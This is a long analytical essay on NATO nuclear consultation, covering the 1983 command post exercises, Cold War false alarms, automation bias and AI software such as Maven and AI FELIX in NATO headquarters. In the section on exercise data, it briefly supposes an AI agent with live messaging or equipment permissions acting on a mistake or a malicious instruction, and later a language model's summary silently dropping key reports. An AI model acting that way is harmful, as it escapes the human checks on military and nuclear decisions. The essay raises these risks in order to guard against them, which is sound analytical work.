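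Skipping these steps makes an exercise run faster than a crisis would. A player who assumes that fifteen parliaments and cabinets have agreed can move straight to the next message. Using the timings from such an exercise to measure NATO's speed would therefore leave out the time the political work takes.

The planners of WINTEX-CIMEX 83 settled some of the largest questions in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise WINTEX-CIMEX 83* (1982) sets out the American plan as it stood eight months before the exercise. The exercise would begin with a week of "pre-play", from 17 to 23 February 1983, in which US headquarters would work eight hours a day, including the weekend, so that they could consult across the Atlantic. All players would accept the decisions that the planners had already made for that week. A crisis phase would then last until 3 March, followed by a war phase from 4 to 9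 March. In the war phase, NATO would first defend itself successfully without nuclear weapons. "Orange", the fictional enemy modelled on the Soviet bloc, would then step up its attack enough to justify a request for first nuclear use.

The planners thus knew in July 1982 that NATO's commanders would have grounds to ask for nuclear weapons the following March. The plan aimed to test nuclear consultation with the NAC and the Defence Planning Committee, and to see how NATO coped when satellite links and other communications failed. Such an exercise can show whether messages get through and whether staffs know the procedure, but not whether governments would have judged nuclear use necessary, and it is a poor guide to how long they would have argued about it.

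During the exercise, NATO's equipment rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages (48 percent) that the Pentagon sent to NATO headquarters in Belgium, according to briefing slides released by the US Air Force and summarized in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013). The slides attribute this mainly to data security and to differences in national forces, doctrine and tactics. Not all of these messages concerned nuclear weapons, but a nuclear request would have had to pass between the same national and allied systems, and faster transmission would not have prevented a rejection.

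The slides also called for more political input from Washington and a "more timely response" to political consultations. In 1969 the United States had opposed a detailed procedure because it feared that consulting allies would hold up the American decision. Fourteen years later, American reviewers found that the people standing in for Washington in an exercise were slow to answer. Representatives of the defense secretary's office wanted more senior players next time, so a real president might have been quicker. But the exercise shows that the nuclear power's own staff can delay consultation as easily as a reluctant ally can.

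The slides also contained a warning about confusion over the American nuclear part of the exercise and a possible lack of control over nuclear procedures.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual command post exercise to practise the move from conventional to nuclear fighting. In a command post exercise, headquarters exchange messages about an imaginary war and no troops take part. SHAPE, SACEUR's headquarters, later wrote a summary with approximate times, and Jones published it.

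In the script, Orange attacked on 4 November, three days before the exercise began, and was using chemical weapons throughout SACEUR's area by the end of 6 November. The exercise then ran as follows:

- 7 November: early in the day, SACEUR asked for political guidance on the use of nuclear weapons.
- 8 November: in the morning he requested a first nuclear strike, against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Approval came that evening.
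- 9 November: NATO used the weapons in the morning, but Orange kept attacking. Late in the day SACEUR requested a second strike.
- 10 November: approval came in the afternoon.
- 11 November: NATO carried out the second strike in the morning, and the exercise ended on schedule.

The first strike came about a day after it was requested, and the second came well over a day after. The first request was approved the same day, and the second after a night and part of a day. In both cases, a night then passed between the approval and the strike. Drafting or delivering the request faster would not have shortened that wait.

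These times do not show how long NATO governments would deliberate, because the political authorities did not take part. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the British Ministry of Defence provided small "response cells", teams that answer messages on behalf of people who are not playing. No other country supplied a cell, and the exercise's directing staff played NATO's part. SACEUR was played by his deputy, Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry.

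The planners also had to fit two nuclear strikes into five days. An ally that asked for another two days to try diplomacy would have spoiled the exercise. The pace of roughly a day for each cycle therefore shows what the planners assumed or found convenient. Real governments might have taken much longer to approve the first strike, or a frightened leader might have approved it within the hour.

An exercise on this scale can also alarm the side watching it. Jones notes that Able Archer 83 included new release procedures, which involved consulting cells in Washington and London, and a move from permanent to alternate war headquarters. Both matched signs Soviet intelligence had been told to look for. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 reported that Soviet air units in Germany and Poland had gone on high alert during the exercise and readied nuclear strike forces. But when SHAPE's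 historian interviewed senior participants in 2006, none recalled an unusual Soviet reaction, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. If a real consultation provoked such an alert, the allies might have to decide sooner than they had planned.

### A time budget

A simple sum shows how much decision time a request leaves the allies:

**deliberation = available time − (detection and messages) − (final decision and execution)**

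Available time runs from the first sign that nuclear weapons might be needed to the last moment when using them would still serve its purpose. Detection and messages cover noticing and assessing the danger, drafting the request and getting it to the allies. Final decision and execution cover the nuclear leader's own choice, the order and the crews' work.

The hours in the following example are invented. They do not come from any exercise or any estimate of how well current software works.

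| Invented case | Available time | Detection and messages | Final decision and execution | Left for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow messages | 24 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Software speeds up detection and messages | 24 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Same software, but a shorter crisis | 12 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 hours |

In the second case the software saves five hours, and the allies gain all of them for deliberation. In the third it saves the same five hours, but the crisis is twelve hours shorter, so the allies have seven fewer hours to deliberate than in the first case. Faster processing lengthens deliberation when it saves more time than the crisis loses and the allies receive the hours saved. If the available time fell to nineteen hours, the allies would again have ten hours to deliberate, and if it fell further they would have less.

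Detection and messages took six hours at the start, so software could save at most six hours, even if it made them instantaneous. In a twelve-hour crisis, that would still leave only four hours for deliberation. To get back to ten hours of deliberation, NATO would have to fit everything else into two. That would mean cutting the time for the nuclear leader to decide and for the crews to check their orders, both steps at which a person could still catch a mistake.

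The calculation gives three hours whether the front will collapse after twelve hours or leaders have only come to expect an answer by then. But if the front would hold for twenty-four hours, an ally could ask the nuclear power to wait.

The sum is too simple because the steps could overlap. Whiskey messages let some deliberation start while the commander was still preparing the request. Better warning could also let the allies start deliberating sooner. If software detected the danger four hours earlier in the third case, and the commander told the allies at once, they would have seven hours instead of three. But the warning would have to be right. A false one could start a nuclear consultation over an attack that was not happening, and the allies would need some of the extra hours to find that out.

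In the second case, if officers at an American headquarters spent the five saved hours refining their preferred option, the allies would still have only ten hours and would be responding to a more finished plan. Rogers's practice of writing to all the defence ministers and both nuclear powers at the same time would prevent part of this, provided he also sent everyone the early notification.

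## The false alarms of 1979 and 1983: automated warning and human checks

Warning systems on both sides of the Cold War falsely reported nuclear attacks. On 9 November 1979 American screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and on 26 September 1983 Soviet screens showed a small American one. In both cases people decided within minutes that the alarm was false, but for different reasons. The check that worked in 1979 would have been of little use in 1983.

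### 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, gathered satellite and radar data in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where its computers processed the data and sent warnings to other command posts. In 1979 NORAD was still bringing in a new computer system, and it tested software on the machines that handled live warnings. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money for one.

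On 9 November part of a test scenario, a simulated Soviet attack, got into the live warning display. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) sent on under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In Brown's account, the alarm ran as follows:

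1. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The duty staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures.
2. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They also received data directly from the sensors. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles.
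3. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the conference that would have included the president.
4. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the attack false.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off, but the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

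Other accounts are less reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. The headline of a later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 missiles instead of some 200. It adds that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", two minutes after Brown's conference had supposedly ruled this out. Brown was writing to reassure the president, so his six-minute figure is uncertain.

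The best-known story about the false alarm of 9 November 1979 may describe a different one, on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November, but the hour and the numbers fit the June alarm at least as well. That alarm began at 2.26 a.m., and its cause was a faulty chip that put the digit 2 where there should have been zeros.

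NORAD never fully established what went wrong in November. Its commander reported the following March that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The remedy was a separate test site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall because people had been able to override the computer. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that, in this and the later alarms, American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that they could have gone much worse during a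 crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

### When the allies found out

Six minutes was too short for nuclear consultation, and the Athens Guidelines had provided for the least consultation in the event of a nuclear attack. But two allies were more closely involved in the warning system than the rest. Brown noted that it sent such warnings automatically to command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom, and Canadian officers served in NORAD. They could help judge whether an attack was real, but this did not amount to having a say in the response.

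The other allies learned of the alarm from the press. The Dutch defence ministry, which expected a question in parliament on 15 November, urgently asked Washington for the facts and got the gist of them on 14 November. Washington did not arrange a briefing for all the allies until 28 November, nineteen days after the alarm. The instructions for it went to the American mission at NATO in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

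Moscow influenced this timing. In his *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) had protested that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NATO ministers were due to decide in December whether to base new American missiles in Europe. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the protest the start of a propaganda campaign that might affect that decision. The State Department told its diplomats to brief the allies in order to avoid "damaging rumors and unnecessary concern", and to stress how well the safeguards had worked.

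The briefing was fairly accurate about the cause of the alarm, although Sagan found that it misstated why the fighters took off. Even so, an ally judging how far to trust American warning data had to rely on an account that Washington wrote partly to protect the missile decision.

### 26 September 1983

The evidence on the Soviet alarm is much thinner, and most of it comes from what Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, told interviewers years later. A newly installed satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a few missiles, usually given as five. Petrov's orders were to pass the alert on. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he refused to send it to Moscow. In other accounts, he called his superiors but told them the system had malfunctioned.

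Petrov said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also distrusted such a new system. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not have detected any below the horizon, so at first this was weak evidence of a false alarm. He is usually said to have decided in about five minutes that the alarm was false, though he was not certain and had to wait for confirmation. The usual explanation is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

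In 1979 the false attack was large and looked much like what officers expected of a real one, so Petrov's reasoning would have helped them little, but their satellites showed no launches. In 1983 the satellites caused the error, and the radars could not yet disprove the warning. Petrov had to rely on his idea of how an enemy would behave. This led him to the right conclusion that night, but it would have misled him if the United States had really begun an attack with a few missiles, for instance to destroy Soviet command posts.

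NATO governments had no part in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which became public only after the Cold War. If Soviet leaders had believed it and fired, the allies would have had minutes to respond to a real nuclear attack. The alarm came about six weeks before NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise.

### Independent confirmation

American warning officers relied on dual phenomenology, which means checking a reported attack with two kinds of sensor that respond to different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine, and a radar detects the missile as a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud may register as heat on the satellite's sensor, but the radar would have no object to track. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), call dual phenomenology a critical feature of the warning system's design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

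On 3 October 1979, a single radar set off a false alarm. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that one of three radars on the American west coast had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The Pentagon had woken Odom at four in the morning, and he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

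Several displays can agree without independently confirming an attack. In the June 1980 alarm, SAC's display showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. The Pentagon's display later showed missiles too. Both displays received messages from the same NORAD equipment. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test its lines, normally with zeros for the number of attacking missiles, but a faulty chip in the equipment was changing the numbers. NORAD's own staff saw no attack, and they had no screen showing what they were sending to others.

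SAC's crews went to their bombers and started the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers worked out within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. The randomness of the errors helped expose the fault. If the chip had sent every command post data showing the same steadily growing attack, only the lack of sensor detections would have shown that the warning was false.

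Independent sensors also cannot establish why a real missile was launched. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. More sensors would have confirmed that the missile existed and could have shown where it was going, but officers also needed to know why it had been fired.

### Why most alarms are false

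Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why:

**P(attack | alarm) = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))**

Here *p* is the chance, before any alarm, of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance that the detector raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* is the chance that it raises an alarm if there is no attack.

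Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of peaceful days. Over a million days, it would raise about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 1,000, even though the detector is right on 99.9 percent of days.

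A second detector with the same accuracy changes this a great deal, provided that its errors have nothing to do with those of the first:

| Invented case | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A second, independent detector also raises one | about 1 in 2 |
| A second screen repeats the first detector's data | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A second, independent detector shows nothing | about 1 in 100,000 |
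| One detector raises an alarm in a crisis, when leaders already put the day's chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |

A second screen that repeats the first one's data adds no evidence of an attack, although an officer who sees the two match may well feel more certain. The crisis case supports Sagan's worry, because officers who could safely doubt a single alarm in a quiet week would find it very hard to dismiss in a tense one, even though the detector would be no more reliable.

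The American records show the same pattern. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, at which duty officers dealt with sensor readings that posed no threat or with changes to the sensors. Officers held another 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America, none of which proved to be an attack. They took four cases to the next level, the threat assessment conference, the last time partly to make sure everyone knew that the June alarm was over. None went on to the conference that would have included the president.

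Officers who see this many false alarms may start to expect them. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of bad data, while everyone was looking for the fault. An enemy could try to create that situation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, can lead people to act on a false alarm or to overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

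Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people rely on AI advice in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice, which came from an AI system for some and a human analyst for others. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how confident participants were in themselves and whether they had been told that the AI had been tested.

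The participants were ordinary members of the public and nothing depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained warning officer would make the same mistake. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI might be worse than none if it teaches staff enough to trust a system but too little to see where it fails. An officer who has watched a system work well for five years has fewer reasons to doubt it than Petrov had to doubt his, which he knew was new.

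Procedures can have the same effect as the bias. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack, which left him no time to question what the screen showed. The rule was reasonable because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting their engines commits nobody to an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's messages with the data that came directly from the sensors. Like any human check in a warning system, this used some of the time that the system was built to save.

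### AI in early warning

In missile warning, the choice is mostly about what further work to give computers.

The case for AI is strongest in filtering. The satellites of 1980 compared each source of heat with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and many natural events looked similar. Engineers could make the system less sensitive and risk missing an attack, or keep it sensitive and accept more false alarms. A model that was better at telling missiles from clouds could reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. If it cut false alarms to a tenth in the invented example and still caught 99 percent of attacks, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Officers would have fewer alarms and could take each one more seriously. Software might also detect within seconds that the display did not match the satellite data, which took people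 about a minute in 1979.

Better filtering would matter most to the other allies in a conventional war, when a false report of Russian nuclear preparations could cut consultation short.

However, no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a model on test launches and simulations. Nobody could be sure how it would behave in a real attack or in unusual conditions, such as the sunlit clouds of 1983. Officers might also be unable to find out why it raised an alarm. The faulty chip of June 1980 was easier to catch because it produced nonsense, whereas a model is more likely to fail by producing something plausible with a confidence score attached. The radar of October 1979 showed that high confidence can accompany a simple mistake.

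A more serious danger arises if one model combines all the sensor data into a single rating. Officers stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing NORAD's processed data with what the sensors were showing. Officers who saw only a combined rating of, say, 94 percent would have nothing to compare it with, even though the rating would draw on more data than any one screen.

It therefore matters a great deal where AI is used in the warning system. A model that sorts the signals from one kind of sensor, and lets the people on duty still see the readings from other kinds, could reduce false alarms without weakening the check that worked in 1979. A model that replaces the separate readings with its own summary would remove that check, and would have to be far more reliable than the old system to make up for the loss. These are inferences from older technology, and there is no public record of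 how a modern AI model has performed in live nuclear warning.

### Exercise data without a label

Military exercises could produce a fault similar to that of November 1979. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a 2026 analysis, warns that fictional material made or processed by AI could lose its exercise label and reach people dealing with real events.

The article describes a hypothetical exercise that includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarizes it, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. At some point, the label marking the strike as part of an exercise is lost. An officer then has three documents that agree with one another but all come from the same invented event. They repeat a single source, like the repeated screen in the Bayes example, but the repetition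 may be harder to recognize because each document is worded differently.

Access to other software creates a more direct risk. During an exercise, an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks with other tools, might have permission to use live messaging or equipment controls. A mistake or a malicious instruction could then have real effects, even if the agent had been instructed in writing to treat everything as an exercise.

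Eurasia Review reports no case in which this has happened. It mentions two events from October 2026: a planning exercise in which a US Army corps tried out AI tools with British and Polish partners, and STEADFAST DUEL 2026, a NATO exercise with about 8,000 participants from all 32 allies. Neither event's announcement mentioned a breach caused by AI.

The article recommends marking exercise material so that every summary and export still shows its origin, and giving training software permissions that expire and cannot authorize real operations. Exercise staff should also test these barriers by deliberately removing a label and seeing how far the material spreads. The controls would apply to what the output can do outside the exercise, so the fictional war could remain as demanding as before, though some planners may object that more controls would make exercises slow and artificial.

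NORAD's remedy of moving its tests to a separate site would be difficult to copy here, because large exercises use real headquarters, networks and aircraft. Sensors would also be less help. In 1979 officers could look for 200 missiles and find none. Satellites and radar could not check an invented report that a Russian commander had received permission to use nuclear weapons, and an intelligence service could take days to do so.

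## AI software in NATO's commands and political staffs

The AI assistants in Eurasia Review's scenario are hypothetical, but NATO has bought or is developing software for similar work. Its military headquarters use an American system that combines intelligence and suggests targets. Other programs sort incoming documents, answer staff officers' questions or look for early signs of a crisis. NATO has announced no nuclear role for any of them, but they could affect a nuclear decision by changing how quickly a conventional war moves and what leaders know about it.

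### Maven Smart System NATO

Google was the first contractor for the US military's Project Maven. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, another American company, later built the Maven Smart System. NATO's communications and information agency, the NCIA, finalized the purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the purchase as one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months from stating the requirement to buying the system. Allied Command Operations, which SACEUR leads from SHAPE, uses the system.

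The system combines data that headquarters used to keep separate. By June 2026 NATO had connected 15 other systems to it, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). The data include drone video, satellite images, radar readings and intercepted messages, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Times report. Image-recognition software marks possible targets and troop movements on operators' screens. The system also proposes courses of action, with the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required.

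Commanders and their staffs decide what to do with these proposals. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, compares such software to a "Digital Staff Officer". It would give a commander several "pre-vetted" options and their likely consequences, and the commander would choose.

The system reached what SHAPE calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. In the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), David said this allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". SHAPE and the NCIA did not mention nuclear planning or consultation when they announced the system, and "everything" is too vague to be evidence of a nuclear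 role.

Full capability meant the system had met the command's requirements. NATO has not shown that commanders make better decisions with it. Janes quoted NATO's Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." The system already has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

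NATO's exercise planners also use the system. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes one tool that drafts the invented events of an exercise and another that proposes the enemy's responses. Staff can edit the output of both. Invented attacks and real intelligence may therefore pass through the same platform, although NATO has reported no mix-up. The platform's file tags may offer a safeguard. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's chief of AI, told AFCEA that if an ally marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the file can keep it out of targeting work. A similar tag might carry the exercise label that Eurasia Review recommends for every summary.

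### Sorting documents and looking for early signs

Allied Command Transformation, NATO's command for developing new methods and equipment, has built an assistant called AI FELIX for the routine job of processing the hundreds of formal documents that reach NATO's headquarters each day. Staff used to record each document's author, classification and subject and send it to the right team. According to the command's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI FELIX now does this with little human help, and the teams that receive the documents act on them. The command expects the tool to have more than 20,000 users and mentions no nuclear role for it. A wrongly labelled document could reach the right people late, as it could when staff did the labelling.

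A related assistant, AIDA, answers staff officers' questions on NATO's classified network and cites its source documents. The command wants later versions to draft documents, and imagines each officer having a team of AI agents to do research and prepare briefings.

Political-Military Assisted Decision Making, or PM-ADM, is more ambitious. Allied Command Transformation was still developing it in April 2025 and described its intended operation roughly as follows:

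1. The system takes in data around the clock from older command systems and from open sources.
2. It compares the new information with an ontology, a structured description of the things NATO cares about and how they are connected.
3. If something might affect NATO's strategic priorities, the system adds it to a store of knowledge and draws further conclusions by logical rules.
4. AI agents look for gaps in this knowledge and suggest how to fill them.
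5. Analysts see the results in charts and other analytical tools.

The aim is to notice small signs that mean little separately but may together reveal a danger, early enough for NATO to prevent an attack. Suppose that a Russian regiment cancelled leave, a railway changed its freight timetable and a military hospital ordered more blood. Analysts in three offices might each ignore one report, but a system that connected the reports could prompt someone to look into them.

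Allied Command Transformation does not say which officials would act on such a warning, and it reports no test results and mentions no nuclear role for the system. The design also carries a risk because the system stores its conclusions and can use them in later assessments. If it wrongly concluded in March that a regiment had moved, it might treat the move as fact when assessing a new report in April. An analyst would have to trace both conclusions back to the original reports to find the mistake.

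### How conventional software could affect a nuclear decision

Even if governments keep AI out of NC3, Shanahan notes, the output of a language model used for an ordinary military purpose could find its way into nuclear planning without anyone saying where it came from. For NATO, the route might run like this:

1. Software helps armed forces find and strike targets sooner, so a conventional war moves faster.
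2. One side begins to lose earlier, or fears for its leaders or nuclear forces, and the question of nuclear use arises sooner.
3. Leaders face that question with an account of the war that software has helped to select.

The evidence is strongest for faster targeting. Published figures come from Allied Command Transformation, the Times report, the director of a US intelligence agency quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), and a think tank cited in Akita's *How AI speeds ‘kill chain’ in US attacks on Iran* (2026).

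| Task | Reported saving | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling and routing documents with AI FELIX | 80 percent less processing time | Allied Command Transformation |
| One US targeting cell's work in an exercise, from detection to attack | minutes instead of hours | US agency director, in Breaking Defense |
| Intelligence analysis with Maven | 20 operators instead of about 2,000 specialists | The Times, as relayed by 24 Канал |
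| Intelligence analysis before the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader | about 90 minutes instead of 100 days for 328 analysts | Al Habtoor Research Centre, in Akita |

None of these figures is backed by a published test comparing similar staff doing the same job with and without the software. In May 2026, NATO's training centres were still setting up such a comparison for exercise planning. The first two figures also come from organizations that run the systems they describe. Still, all the accounts suggest that the software saves time, and it would be surprising if software that sorts thousands of images saved none. It is less certain how much it would speed up a whole war, since troops still have to travel and be supplied with fuel and ammunition.

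Reports from the war against Iran suggest how fast targeting has become in combat. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli forces killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, which has links to the United Arab Emirates, put the time from acquiring the target to completing the strike at 11 minutes and 23 seconds. The figure is unofficial, and there is reason for some caution about it because it is so precise for a secret operation. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ministers could not have considered targets individually at that rate, although planners may have prepared much of the list before the war.

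People reportedly gave final approval for the attack on Khamenei. On the same day, a bomb hit an elementary school in southern Iran and killed many civilians, including children. Akita does not establish whether software contributed to the school strike. If a person also approved that strike, doing so did not prevent the deaths.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show whether faster targeting would lead governments to make nuclear decisions sooner. But Russian leaders who believed that NATO could find and kill them within minutes might ready their nuclear forces earlier, or authorize commanders in advance to use them. NATO's software might also recommend an attack on a launcher that could carry nuclear missiles, and officers might approve the attack before any government had considered how Moscow would interpret it.

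But faster targeting could also help NATO's conventional defence hold, which might delay a request for selective release or make it unnecessary. The outcome would depend on which side gained more from the software. The reported time savings don't show which side that would be, because they come from a few tasks and leave out the enemy's response.

### What leaders would see

NATO's own descriptions show that software already selects some of what its commanders see. Human staffs have always done this too, and they can have bad reasons for what they select. At Fallex 68, officers had an incentive to make their position look hopeless so that a nuclear request would succeed. A corps would find it harder to mislead higher headquarters with a slanted request if both could see the same data on the front.

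Software could also hide an omission. A language model at a corps headquarters might condense a hundred reports into one page and leave out two that mention an unused reserve brigade. If the army group quotes the page and SHAPE quotes the army group, ministers would read that the corps has no reserves left. Governments might then discuss nuclear use a day too early, even though nobody lied and each headquarters cited its source. Automation bias would make the omission harder to catch.

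David proposes to address such errors with what he calls data lineage, a record of where each piece of information came from, how it was processed and which application changed it. This would help an officer who doubted a statement and had time to look it up. It would be less useful against omissions, because a record of the sources behind a sentence does not show what the software left out. To find that, the officer would have to go back to the hundred reports.

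Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In September 2025 he considered language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. The models have improved since then and may make fewer errors, but busy officers may also check their output less. Disclosure would be just as useful with a better model, since a minister who knew that software had written a summary could ask to see the most important reports behind it.

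### American plans to connect the networks

US plans could connect conventional and nuclear systems more directly. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a US programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes the programme's 2022 strategy. JADC2's functions are to sense, make sense and act, and AI mainly helps to "make sense" of incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into the programme. A broader version, Combined JADC2, extends the network to important allies.

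Integrating NC3 could mean little more than making sure that nuclear and conventional commanders can exchange information, without giving AI a part in nuclear orders. Allies could also join the network without seeing American nuclear communications, since members of a network can share some data without having access to the rest. Fujimoto and Benz also report that in 2025 the US Congress's audit office recommended a framework to guide investment in the combined programme and measure its progress, which suggests that much of the programme was still unsettled.

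Nuclear AI does not seem to be a priority in Washington either. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that work on it continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If they are right, AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions through these conventional tasks than through NC3 in the near future.

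Connected networks could help a president and allied leaders see a conventional crisis sooner and in more detail. They could also carry a mistaken report from a conventional headquarters to nuclear commanders before anyone had checked it. The danger would depend largely on whether those commanders could still compare the report with a source outside the network.

### One picture for thirty-two allies

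Shared software could greatly help allies consult. In 1979 most allies learned of the NORAD false alarm from the press. In a future crisis, a shared system could show many allied officers the same map and reports within minutes. According to the Times report, Maven would raise an alert if Russia moved elite airborne troops closer to the Baltic states. Such a move might come days before any fighting, and governments could use those days to talk.

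With a common picture, allies could also settle some arguments quickly, and would not have to spend the first hours of a crisis establishing whether they were discussing the same regiment. David says the system gives all 32 members' forces a common vocabulary for their data, so that a "jet" in one country's system counts as an "air platform" in another's.

Yet allies on the same system may see different information. NATO controls access according to a user's identity and need to know, and a country that supplies intelligence can restrict who sees it and how NATO uses it. Countries would share much less without these protections, but an official who cannot see a report may not know it exists. If the United States restricted the evidence behind a warning, one government could see evidence of an incoming attack while another saw only a troop movement, and each might think the other was unreasonable.

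Political officials might have even less access. NATO bought the system for Allied Command Operations, and AFCEA does not say whether the 10,000 users include ambassadors' staffs or officials in national capitals. Ambassadors who had to rely on a military briefing would see only part of the common picture. They could ask questions, but SHAPE would already have had time to study the options.

If the designers of a common vocabulary classified a launcher that can fire nuclear missiles as ordinary artillery, every headquarters using that vocabulary might underestimate the danger of attacking the launcher. SHAPE says Maven can work with any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, so staff could ask two models the same question. If both relied on the same wrong label, their agreement would be little evidence that the answer was right. As in the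 false alarm of 1980, when screens repeated the warning, officers would need evidence that had reached them by another route.

Some of those paths may be disappearing. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data. Fewer systems mean less confusion and less work for the people who move data between them, but can also mean fewer chances for two teams to reach different answers and ask why.

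### Dependence on an American supplier

NATO's choice of Palantir has divided the allies. France and Germany worried about relying on the company, according to 24 Канал, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system. The Dutch House of Representatives, however, wanted an alternative to Palantir within two years, AFCEA reports. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* says the allies' disagreement explains why NATO did not name Palantir when it announced full capability in June.

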